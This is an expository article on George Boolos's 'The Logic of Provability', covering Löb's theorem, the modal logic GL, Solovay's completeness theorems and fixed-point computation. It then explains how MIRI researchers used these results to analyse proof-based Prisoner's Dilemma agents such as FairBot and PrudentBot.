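# Boolos's The Logic of Provability and its use in MIRI's work on modal agents

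## The book, Löb's theorem and the logic GL

George Boolos's *The Logic of Provability* (1993) is the standard textbook on provability logic, a branch of modal logic. Modal logic adds to propositional logic a symbol □, the box, which traditionally means "necessarily". In provability logic the box means "it is provable in some fixed axiom system that". The system is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. Boolos, a philosopher and logician at MIT who died in 1996, had already written *The Unprovability of Consistency* (1979) on the same subject, and Cambridge University Press describes the later book as a fully rewritten successor. The National Science Foundation (1988) awarded $18,000 for it, on the ground that the field had grown greatly since Boolos finished the first book in 1976.

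From 2012 on, the book gained readers at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of AI safety. They were studying programs that each decide what to do by proving theorems about another program, which may in turn prove theorems about the first. A rule such as "cooperate if there is a proof that the other program cooperates" can be written as a short formula with a box in it, and provability logic gives a mechanical way to work out what follows from a set of such formulas.

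### Proofs as numbers

The language of PA has symbols for zero, the successor function ("plus one"), addition and multiplication. Six axioms govern these: zero is not a successor, different numbers have different successors, two equations define addition step by step, and two more define multiplication the same way. The remaining axioms are the instances of induction, one for each formula: if the formula holds of zero, and holds of x+1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number.

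In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how to express claims about proofs in arithmetic by coding formulas as numbers. *Provability Logic* (Church, 2022) gives a simple scheme that assigns each symbol a whole number and codes a string of symbols with numbers a, b, c, … as 2^a × 3^b × 5^c × …, using one prime for each place in the string. Since a number has only one factorization into primes, anyone can recover the string from the code. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it gets a number in the same way. The notation ⌜A⌝ stands for the number of the formula A.

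A proof can be checked mechanically by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. PA can represent any mechanical check, so there is an arithmetical formula Pf(y, x) that PA proves when y codes a proof of the formula coded by x, and refutes otherwise. The provability predicate Bew(x), from the German *Beweis* ("proof"), is the formula "there is a y such that Pf(y, x)". From here on, □A abbreviates Bew(⌜A⌝).

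This predicate is true when there is a proof, so PA can verify it by checking that proof, but to refute it PA would have to exclude infinitely many candidates at once. In the National Science Foundation abstract's example, a theory of this kind can prove that "2+2=4" is provable in it but, if it is consistent, cannot prove even that "2+2=5" is unprovable in it.

Three facts about Bew(x) carry most of the theory. Martin Löb isolated them in the 1950s, in place of a more complicated list that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had drawn up in 1939. Writing PA ⊢ A for "PA proves A", they are:

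1. If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
2. PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. PA ⊢ □A → □□A.

Condition 1 holds because PA can check the proof of A. Condition 2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding one line gives a proof of B. Condition 3 holds because the argument for condition 1 can be carried out inside PA.

The other tool is the diagonal lemma, which produces self-reference. For any formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence ψ such that PA ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝). The construction uses the computable function d that sends the number of a formula B(x) to the number of B(⌜B⌝), the sentence obtained by putting the formula's own number in place of its variable. Let φ(x) be the formula "F holds of d(x)", and let ψ be φ(⌜φ⌝). Then ψ is equivalent to "F holds of d(⌜φ⌝)". Since d(⌜φ⌝) is the number of φ(⌜φ⌝), which is ψ, this is equivalent to F(⌜ψ⌝).

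### Löb's theorem

Gödel applied the lemma to "x is not provable" and obtained a sentence G equivalent to its own unprovability. G is true, and PA does not prove it. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case: what if PA ⊢ B ↔ □B, so that B is equivalent to its own provability? At first sight B could be provable and true, or unprovable and false, with nothing to decide between the two. Löb settled the question three years later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, by proving something more general:

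Löb's theorem: if PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.

Henkin's sentence satisfies the hypothesis, so PA proves it, and it is true.

For the proof, suppose that PA ⊢ □A → A. Each line below is a theorem of PA.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → A), by the diagonal lemma with "Bew(x) → A" as F(x).
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → A)), by condition 1 applied to the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □A), by condition 2, used twice.
4. □ψ → □□ψ, by condition 3.
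5. □ψ → □A, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □ψ → A, from line 5 and the supposition that □A → A.
7. ψ, since line 6 is the right-hand side of line 1.
8. □ψ, by condition 1 applied to line 7.
9. A, from lines 6 and 8.

The argument is related to Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then A" can apparently be used to prove any A. The paradox disappears when provability replaces truth, because line 6 does not follow without the supposition.

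Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is ⊥, a fixed contradiction such as 0=1. The implication □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. So if PA proves its own consistency, PA proves ⊥. Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA + ¬A proves ¬□A, which amounts to the consistency of PA + ¬A. By Gödel's theorem, PA + ¬A is therefore inconsistent, so PA proves A.

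Löb's theorem is surprising because the implications □A → A are all true. PA proves only truths about the natural numbers, so if PA proves A, then A holds. Yet PA proves such an implication only when it already proves A, even if A looks harmless. In those cases the implication is trivial, since a theorem follows from anything. Church calls such theories "maximally modest". A program that reasons in PA therefore cannot, in general, move from "PA proves A" to A in the middle of a proof, though its designer can see that the step is safe.

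Löb's theorem also gives a method of proof. To prove A, it is enough to derive A from the assumption that A is provable. This use of the theorem matters most for the agents MIRI's researchers studied.

### The axioms of GL

The proof of Löb's theorem uses nothing about PA except the diagonal lemma and the three conditions. It can be carried out within PA, which gives a formalized version of the theorem, PA ⊢ □(□A → A) → □A. Timothy Smiley first stated this as a principle of modal logic in a 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics.

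Boolos calls the system built on this principle GL, for Gödel and Löb; other authors call it L, G, KW or PrL. Its axioms are

- all propositional tautologies, including those whose parts contain boxes;
- all distribution axioms, □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- all sentences □(□A → A) → □A.

GL's rules are modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B), necessitation (from A, infer □A) and substitution of any formula for a variable.

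Löb's third condition, □A → □□A, is not on the list because it follows from the listed axioms and rules. Let C be A ∧ □A. GL proves A → (□C → C), because □C implies □A. Hence □A implies □(□C → C), which implies □C by the last axiom. □C in turn implies □□A, because □A is a conjunct of C.

GL also lacks □A → A (what is necessary is true), which the familiar modal systems T, S4, B and S5 all contain. Adding it would make GL inconsistent. One instance is □⊥ → ⊥, from which necessitation gives □(□⊥ → ⊥), the last axiom then gives □⊥, and modus ponens gives ⊥. GL also has theorems that look absurd if the box means necessity. Writing ◇A for ¬□¬A ("A is consistent with PA"), GL proves □◇A → □B for any A and B. In arithmetical terms, if PA proved of even one sentence that it was consistent with PA, then PA would prove everything.

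### Solovay's theorems

Boolos makes the connection between GL and arithmetic precise in his third chapter, *The box as Bew(x)*. He defines a realization as a function * that assigns a sentence of arithmetic to each propositional variable. The translation A* of a modal formula A keeps ⊥ and the connectives as they are and turns □B into Bew(⌜B*⌝). Arithmetical soundness means that if GL proves A, then PA proves A* under every realization. This follows from results already established, because the axioms and rules of GL translate into Löb's conditions, the formalized version of Löb's theorem, and ordinary logic.

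Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976, showing that if PA proves A* under every realization, then GL proves A. So GL already includes every law of provability that can be expressed with boxes and connectives and proved in PA.

The proof copies a finite diagram into arithmetic. Japaridze and de Jongh (1998) give a compact version in a handbook chapter also called *The Logic of Provability*. Suppose GL does not prove A. By an earlier result of Krister Segerberg's, A is then false at the root of some finite tree of "worlds", where □B counts as true at a world if B is true at every world beyond it. Number the worlds from 1, the root, and put an extra world 0 before them. Solovay defined a function h that starts at 0 and goes through the numbers in order, checking whether each one codes a proof in PA. Whenever a number codes a proof that "h does not come to rest at w", for some w beyond h's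 present position, h moves to w. This definition is circular, but diagonalization makes it legitimate. In fact h never moves. If it did, it would come to rest at some w after PA had proved that it does not rest there, and PA proves no falsehoods. But PA cannot rule out any of the worlds as the resting place. Now translate each variable p as "h comes to rest at a world where p is true". PA together with "h rests at 1" refutes A*, just as A is false at world 1. Since that theory is consistent, PA alone does not prove A*.

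Although arithmetic is undecidable, GL is decidable by a search through finite trees, so a computer can settle any question about PA's provability predicate that can be expressed in GL's language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that GL makes unprovable sentences easy to obtain. For example, a small tree shows that GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, so PA neither proves nor refutes some sentence of arithmetic.

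Solovay's second theorem is that the system GLS proves exactly the formulas that are true under every realization, including some, such as ¬□⊥, whose translations PA does not prove. The axioms of GLS are the theorems of GL and all sentences □A → A, and its only rule is modus ponens. It omits necessitation for the reason given above. Lecture notes from MIT, also titled *The Logic of Provability*, show that a formula A belongs to GLS exactly when GL derives A from the implications □B → B for those □B that occur inside A, so GLS is decidable too.

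Little of this depends on PA in particular. GL is the provability logic of a wide range of theories, including some much weaker than PA, as long as they prove no false statements of a simple existential kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as both a strength and a weakness, since GL cannot be used to distinguish those theories.

### PA+n

GL can express provability in certain theories stronger than PA, and the work on agents relies on this. Boolos writes □ⁿ for a row of n boxes, so □⁰A is A and □ⁿ⁺¹A is □□ⁿA. Let PA+n be PA with the extra axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥. PA+0 adds only ¬⊥, so it is PA itself. PA+1 adds ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent.

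PA+2 adds ¬□□⊥, "PA does not prove that PA is inconsistent", which is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1. In general, PA+n is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, that is, when PA proves □ⁿ⊥. The consistency of PA+n is therefore expressed by ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥, which is the axiom that PA+(n+1) adds to PA. All these axioms are true, and by Gödel's theorem none of the theories proves the next one's axiom, so each theory is strictly stronger than the one before it.

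A proof in PA+n is a proof in PA that may use ¬□ⁿ⊥ as a premise. PA+n therefore proves A exactly when PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → A, and the formula □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → A) expresses the provability of A in PA+n without a new symbol. The same system of formulas can thus describe both an agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 and one that searches in PA.

PA+1's added strength is limited. It proves □A → A when A is ⊥, but not when A is □⊥. If it proved □□⊥ → □⊥, then with its own axiom ¬□⊥ it would prove ¬□□⊥, which expresses its own consistency.

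### The plan of the book and its reception

Boolos's first nine chapters lead up to Solovay's theorems. They introduce GL and PA, connect them through PA's provability predicate Bew(x), and give the possible-worlds semantics and the completeness proofs. They then cover formulas without variables and the fixed point theorem, which lets GL eliminate self-reference of the kind used above. Readers interested in agents need little beyond these chapters.

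The other half of the book covers a wide range of topics. Chapter 10 gives a tree method for testing formulas in GL. Chapter 11 weakens the characteristic axiom to □(□A ↔ A) → □A, which is close to what Henkin asked about, and shows that the resulting system is incomplete: no class of possible-worlds diagrams matches it. In chapter 12 the box means "true and provable", so □A → A holds again, as do all the theorems of S4. Chapter 13, on set theory, contains two completeness theorems that Solovay found in the autumn of 1975 and that Boolos says had never been published. One is about truth in all transitive models of set theory, and the other is about truth in all models of a more special sort. Both notions obey logics stronger than GL. Chapter 14 shows that GL is also the logic of provability in analysis (second-order arithmetic) with an infinitary rule.

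Chapters 15 and 16 add a second box for a stronger notion of provability, based on ω-consistency. A theory is ω-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property but also refutes this for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Boolos's example is PA with the false axiom □⊥. This theory is consistent, by Gödel's theorem, but it proves that a proof of ⊥ exists and also refutes every particular candidate proof.

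The last two chapters add quantifiers, which make the logic less well behaved. Valery Vardanyan had shown that no system of axioms yields all and only the always-provable formulas of quantified provability logic. In chapter 18, Boolos shows that a similar result holds even with just a single one-place predicate letter.

Reviewers liked the book. Sergei Artemov, in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, praised its "noble subject, fresh key results, and the gentle, friendly style of the author", and Vann McGee of Rutgers found the writing "unusually kind to the reader". The publisher chose these quotations, and both men had a connection to the book, since the 1988 grant abstract lists them among the logicians whose results it would include. Still, specialists later rated it highly too. The MIT notes call it the "definitive exposition" of the subject, and Japaridze and de Jongh, who dedicated their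 chapter to Boolos's memory, refer readers to it and to Craig Smoryński's 1985 textbook for a full treatment. The publisher's claim that the book gives modal logic its first scientific application since Aristotle is hard to accept, because computer scientists had been using modal logics of time to verify programs since the late 1970s. Boolos warned that the chapters on set theory and analysis are not self-contained and require considerably more logic than the rest.

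## Fixed points and how to compute them

Logicians evaluate modal formulas in Kripke models, such as the finite trees in Solovay's proof. A Kripke model has a set of worlds, an accessibility relation between them, and an assignment that makes each propositional variable true or false at each world. Connectives work at each world as they do in ordinary logic, and □A is true at a world exactly when A is true at every world accessible from it.

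In a model of GL, the accessibility relation is transitive (if x is accessible from w and y from x, then y is accessible from w) and no path from world to world goes on forever. In a finite transitive model, the second condition just means that no world is accessible from itself. These two properties make Löb's axiom □(□A → A) → □A true at every world. Suppose □A is false at w. Then A is false at some world accessible from w. A path through worlds where A is false can't go on forever, so some such path from w ends at a world x where A is false but A is true at every world accessible from x. At x, □A is true and A is false, so □A → A is false. By transitivity x is accessible from w, so □(□A → A) is false at w.

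Conversely, GL proves every formula true throughout all such models. This is the result of Segerberg's that Solovay used. Segerberg proved it in 1971, apparently unaware that GL had anything to do with arithmetic, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Jongh and Kripke found it independently. Boolos sets out the semantics in chapter 4 of *The Logic of Provability* and proves that finite models are enough in chapter 5, *Completeness and decidability of GL and K, K4, T, B, S4, and S5*. For example, a model with a single world that sees nothing and at which p is false shows that GL does not prove □p → p.

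### Ranks and letterless sentences

The rank of a world is the number of steps in the longest path leading out of it. A world of rank 0 sees no worlds, so every sentence □A is true there, even □⊥, because there is no world at which A could fail. PA cannot rule out that it is inconsistent and proves everything, and rank 0 corresponds to this possibility.

A world of rank n sees only worlds of lower rank, and by transitivity it sees at least one of each lower rank. This matters for letterless sentences, which contain no propositional variables and consist only of ⊤, ⊥, connectives and boxes. The truth value of a letterless sentence depends on nothing but rank, and the rule for the box becomes:

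□A holds at rank n exactly when A holds at every rank below n.

So □⊥ holds only at rank 0, □□⊥ holds only at ranks 0 and 1, and in general □ⁿ⊥ holds at exactly the ranks below n. The sentence □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ therefore holds only at rank n.

The rule also simplifies nested boxes. If A holds at every rank, then so does □A, so □A is equivalent to ⊤. Otherwise, let k be the lowest rank at which A fails. Then □A holds at ranks 0 to k and fails above, which makes it equivalent to □ᵏ⁺¹⊥. For example, ¬□⊥ first fails at rank 0, so □¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥, in line with the second incompleteness theorem. Working outward from the innermost boxes, we can turn any letterless sentence into a Boolean combination of sentences of the form □ⁱ⊥. Boolos opens chapter 7 with this normal form theorem, which he calls one of the oldest results of the subject.

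Each □ⁱ⊥ is false from rank i upward. Every letterless sentence therefore has the same truth value at all sufficiently high ranks, and this eventual value is its truth value in arithmetic. Suppose that A is true at every rank from n upward. Then ¬□ⁿ⊥ → A is true at all ranks, so GL proves it, and PA proves its translation. PA+n, whose extra axiom is ¬□ⁿ⊥, therefore proves A. Since the axioms of PA+n are true, A is true. If A is false at every rank from n upward, the same argument applied to ¬A shows that PA+n refutes A.

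So for every letterless sentence there is some n such that PA+n settles it. This is not true of all arithmetic sentences. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the paper that introduced modal agents, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out that no PA+n settles the statement that PA+ω, which combines the axioms of all the theories PA+n, is consistent.

### The fixed point theorem

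In modal terms, a self-referential sentence obtained from the diagonal lemma solves an equivalence p ↔ F(p). Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that such an equivalence can be solved without self-reference if F(p) is modalized in p, meaning that every occurrence of p lies inside a box.

In chapter 8, *The fixed point theorem*, Boolos writes ⊡B for B ∧ □B and states the theorem as follows. If F(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula H that does not contain p, and contains no variables that F(p) lacks, such that

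GL ⊢ ⊡(p ↔ F(p)) ↔ ⊡(p ↔ H).

If we substitute H for p, the right-hand side becomes trivial, so GL ⊢ H ↔ F(H). This means H is a fixed point of F(p).

Fixed points are also unique up to equivalence. If H and I both satisfy Boolos's condition, then GL proves ⊡(p ↔ H) ↔ ⊡(p ↔ I). Substituting H for p makes the left-hand side trivial, so GL ⊢ H ↔ I. A separate uniqueness theorem, which Japaridze and de Jongh trace to a 1976 paper by Claudio Bernardi, needs only the weaker assumption that GL ⊢ H ↔ F(H) and GL ⊢ I ↔ F(I).

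If p occurs outside a box, a fixed point may not exist or may not be unique. For example, no sentence solves p ↔ ¬p, and every sentence solves p ↔ p. In both cases the value of p at a world depends on the value of p at that same world. When p occurs only inside boxes, the value of F(p) at a world depends on p only at the worlds accessible from it, so the values at rank 0 determine those at rank 1, and so on.

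This gives a way to compute H when F(p) contains no variable except p. For example, if F(p) is ¬□p, then □p is true at rank 0, so ¬□p is false there, and so is p. At every higher rank, □p is false because p is false at rank 0, so p is true. H is therefore ¬□⊥, the letterless sentence that is false at rank 0 and true at every other rank. The table gives the values of p for this formula and three others.

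| F(p) | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □p | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ |
| ¬□p | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊤ | ¬□⊥ |
| □¬p | ⊤ | ⊥ | ⊥ | □⊥ |
| ¬□¬p | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |

In the first row, p is Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to □p. No worlds are accessible from a world of rank 0, so □p is true there, and therefore so is p. At each higher rank, p is true because it is true at all lower ranks. Henkin's sentence is therefore equivalent to ⊤ and PA proves it, which was Löb's answer to Henkin's question. In the second row, p is Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent.

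The sentence in the third row is equivalent to the statement that PA refutes it, and hence to the inconsistency of PA. It is false, but PA cannot refute it. The sentence in the last row is equivalent to the statement that it is consistent with PA, and PA refutes it.

One can stop the table early because once □D is false at some rank, it stays false at all higher ranks. If no box changes value from one rank to the next, none will change later. A formula with n boxes therefore settles by rank n. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, a page on an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, uses a bound of this kind to stop at rank 1 for Gödel's sentence.

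### Other variables and several sentences at once

Ranks are not enough when F(p) contains other variables, because two worlds of the same rank can then differ. Arbital describes a method that works on the formula directly. If all occurrences of p lie inside one box, F(p) has the form B(□D(p)). Replacing □D(p) with ⊤ gives the p-free formula B(⊤), and substituting this for p in F(p) gives the fixed point B(□D(B(⊤))).

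For ¬□(q → p), replacing □(q → p) by ⊤ gives ¬⊤, or ⊥. Substituting ⊥ for p gives the fixed point ¬□(q → ⊥), which simplifies to ¬□¬q. So a sentence equivalent to "PA does not prove that q implies this sentence" is equivalent to the statement that q is consistent with PA. The same method applies to the sentence ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem, which satisfies ψ ↔ (□ψ → A). Replacing □ψ by ⊤ gives ⊤ → A, which simplifies to A, so ψ is equivalent to □A → A, the hypothesis of the theorem.

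The method works because, in any model where p ↔ B(□D(p)) holds everywhere, □D(p) and □D(B(⊤)) have the same value at each world w. If □D(p) is true at w, then by transitivity it is true at every world w sees. At all those worlds p has the value of B(⊤), so □D(B(⊤)) is true at w. If □D(p) is false at w, then w sees a world x where D(p) fails, but D(p) holds at every world x sees. □D(p) is then true at x and at every world x sees, so p again has the value of B(⊤) at these worlds. Hence D(B(⊤)) fails at x too, and □D(B(⊤)) is false at w.

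Suppose p occurs in several boxes, so that F(p) is B(□D₁(p), …, □Dₖ(p)). For each i, the method replaces □Dᵢ(p) with ⊤ and finds a fixed point Hᵢ of the resulting formula, which has one fewer box. The fixed point of F(p) is then B(□D₁(H₁), …, □Dₖ(Hₖ)), which differs from F(p) only inside the boxes.

The theorem also covers several sentences that refer to one another, as long as all these references lie inside boxes. One can solve the first equivalence for its own variable, substitute the solution into the others, and continue, much as in solving simultaneous equations. Where there are no other variables, it is easier to fill in the ranks for all the sentences together. For example, let p be equivalent to □q and q to ¬□p:

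| Sentence | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □q | ⊤ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | □⊥ |
| q ↔ ¬□p | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊤ | ¬□□⊥ |

In arithmetic p is false and q is true. PA+1 is strong enough to refute p, but proving q takes PA+2.

### From modal formulas to programs

A claim about what a program does is a sentence of arithmetic, usually a long one that depends on the details of the code. Boolos's form of the theorem applies to such sentences. Suppose PA ⊢ ψ ↔ F(ψ), where ψ is any sentence of arithmetic and the boxes in F stand for provability in PA. By Löb's first condition, PA also proves that this equivalence is provable, so it proves ⊡(ψ ↔ F(ψ)). Since PA proves the translations of GL's theorems, PA ⊢ ψ ↔ H. Two sentences that solve the same equivalence are therefore provably equivalent, however they were constructed.

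*From halting oracles to modal logic*, a post on the research forum that MIRI's circle used, turns this into a procedure. The first step is to write a program that consults a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given computation stops. The oracle lets the program check whether a statement is provable, including a statement about its own output. The next step is to show, by inspecting the code, that the output is a fixed point of some fully modalized formula, one in which every variable lies inside a box. If a letterless sentence is also a fixed point of that formula, PA proves it equivalent to the complicated sentence about the program, so one can reason about the letterless sentence instead of the code.

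### How hard the computation is

GL is decidable, but determining whether it proves a given formula is PSPACE-complete in general. An algorithm can solve this problem with memory polynomial in the formula's length, and every other problem solvable within such a bound can be translated into it. No known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. Pakhomov (2013) notes in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* that the problem is just as hard for formulas with a single variable, but takes only polynomial time for letterless sentences.

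The method of ranks makes the second fact plausible, since a letterless sentence with n boxes needs at most n+1 columns. Löb's axiom is responsible for this. K4, the logic of all transitive models, lacks it, and *Logics with the axiom of convergence* (2025) reports that K4 is PSPACE-complete even for formulas without variables. Extending GL can also remove the advantage. *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard* (2020) proves this for interpretability logic, which adds a connective for the interpretability of one theory in another. Pakhomov proves it for GLP, which has infinitely many boxes for increasingly strong kinds of provability, although there is still a polynomial-time method for any fixed finite number of those boxes.

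Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, discussed the practical side in *A primer on provability logic*, a short guide for other researchers. Fallenstein thought that PSPACE-completeness sounded "pretty bad" but might not matter for formulas as short as theirs. Two other co-authors, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, had written a program that computes what modal agents do against each other, and it was fast enough to verify the paper's examples. Fallenstein did not know whether its techniques would extend to updateless decision theory. They do, partly because the formulas are short and partly because the system of equivalences in both applications has no variables left over, so its solutions are letterless and the ranks can be computed directly.

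### What came from Boolos and what from Lindström

Barasz and colleagues recommend two references on GL, Boolos's book and Per Lindström's 1996 article *Provability logic—a short introduction*. They rely on Lindström for the theorems. Their statement that PA proves the translations of GL's theorems is his Theorem 1, and the existence and uniqueness of fixed points are his Theorems 11 and 12. They use his Lemma 8 to replace a sentence inside a modal formula with a provably equivalent one.

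They make two small additions. First, they note that a fixed point is modalized in every other variable in which the original formula was. This follows from Lindström's proof because his construction, too, changes the formula only inside boxes. Second, they derive the uniqueness of fixed points among sentences of arithmetic from his Theorems 1 and 12.

*A primer on provability logic* likewise recommends Lindström's article and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, but does not list Boolos. In the comments, a reader supplied proofs that the primer had omitted, including one credited to *The Logic of Provability*. This proof shows that two modal fixed points are equivalent in GL, using essentially the argument at the start of Boolos's chapter 8. It is headed as a proof of the uniqueness of arithmetic fixed points, but that result also requires the step from GL to PA. Arbital repeats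 the argument and refers readers to *Computability and Logic*, by Boolos and coauthors, for a proof of the method that replaces boxes by ⊤.

The result on letterless sentences reached MIRI's work less directly. In a footnote, Barasz and colleagues refer to a "folk theorem" that models of GL correspond to chains of ranks, and leave its proof to the reader. A later comment on the post *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* simplified an optimality theorem for updateless decision theory by using the consequence that ¬□ⁿ⊥ settles any letterless sentence once n is large enough. The commenter described this as an unpublished folk theorem, proved only in an alternate draft of the 2014 paper, and hoped to get it into a citable source. According to a follow-up note, it was "in fact shown in Boolos". It follows immediately from the normal form theorem in chapter 7, because ¬□ⁿ⊥ makes every □ⁱ⊥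 with i ≤ n false, and the sentence can then be evaluated with a truth table.

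## Modal agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. With typical payoffs, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so under standard game theory it is the rational choice in a one-shot game. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, though they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

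In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know that they are both rational should expect to reach the same decision, and so should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". The argument is controversial because it is unclear why similar players must choose alike. But if the players are programs that receive each other's source code before choosing, each can try to work out what the other will do.

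### CliqueBot and program equilibrium

Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) independently proposed a program, now known as CliqueBot, that cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz made it part of a general theory, in which he called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Two CliqueBots are an example, since each player gets 2, and a player who switched would face defection and get at most 1.

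CliqueBot is unexploitable: it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But its cooperation is brittle, because changing a comment in the code is enough to end it. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues), a shorter workshop version of the 2014 paper on modal agents, notes that Howard wrote his program in BASIC while McAfee gave a formula of recursion theory, so the two would defect against each other. Having each program cooperate with a list of acceptable programs helps only if the programs' writers anticipated one another.

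A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does, but if both programs do this, neither finishes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a fix in which each program skips the simulation with some small probability, so the chain of simulations eventually stops.

### FairBot

At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, Barasz and colleagues, who included LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky, took another approach: programs that prove theorems about their opponents. Their simplest example, FairBot, cooperates with an opponent X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If X(Y) stands for "X cooperates with Y" and FB for FairBot, the rule is

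FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

The diagonal lemma permits the reference to FairBot in its own definition. FairBot is unexploitable because PA proves only truths about what programs do.

FairBot's behavior against itself is less obvious, since each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question. None answered correctly at first; they either expected both searches to fail or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

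In fact both copies cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. Barasz and colleagues give a proof that also covers two FairBots with different code. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B and □B → A, by the definition of FairBot.
2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), since a proof of a conjunction gives a proof of each part.
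3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

No parallel argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates but does not check for a proof that its opponent defects.

The two FairBots do not need to use the same proof system. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one that searches in PA+1, although these systems contradict each other. Both systems prove everything PA proves, and PA is strong enough for the argument above.

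### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 where it could have had 3. PrudentBot (PB) avoids this with an extra condition that involves DefectBot (DB), a program that always defects:

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot. The second condition excludes opponents that always cooperate.

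PA would be too weak for this condition. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, which would make PA inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove and PA+1 has as an axiom. The same holds for "PrudentBot defects against DefectBot". If PrudentBot ran both searches in PA, it would defect against FairBot and against itself. With PA+1, both opponents pass the DefectBot test, so only □X(PB) is still needed, and cooperation follows by Löb's theorem as before. Using PA+n with larger n would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no risk, because its safety depends only on the search in PA.

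The table gives each row program's action against each column program. Where a program's defection depends on a consistency assumption, the letterless sentence equivalent to its cooperation appears in brackets.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | C |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot | C | D (□⊥) | C | C |
| PrudentBot | D (□□⊥) | D (□⊥) | C | C |

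The entry □□⊥ comes from evaluating PrudentBot's formula by ranks. CooperateBot always cooperates, even with DefectBot, so □X(PB) is true at every rank and ¬X(DB) is ⊥. The other condition becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥). The formula inside the box is true only at rank 0, where □⊥ is true, so the boxed formula is true at ranks 0 and 1 and false from rank 2 upward, just like □□⊥. PrudentBot therefore defects, and PA+2 proves this.

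A commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) called PrudentBot's use of DefectBot as a test case "a little hacked", because what matters is how the opponent responds when PrudentBot itself defects. The post's author proposed a version that tests this directly, but then found that it could not establish cooperation with FairBot. The proof would have needed PA's consistency both inside and outside the hypothetical case, which helped the author see why the original PrudentBot uses PA+1.

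### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that blindly trusts it. Barasz and colleagues argue that seeing this as a virtue treats CooperateBot too much like a person. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put the patient in hospital, where it might cause a larger outbreak, but it almost certainly will not. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot and the patient "cooperates" by going out and infecting friends. Nobody feels obliged to do that in return for the virus not mutating.

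The example is a good argument for defecting against things that cannot predict one's actions. The paper accepts that a virus able to predict its host would be a different case, and that someone who cared about viruses as much as about friends would not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Likewise, concern for a trusting person belongs in the payoffs.

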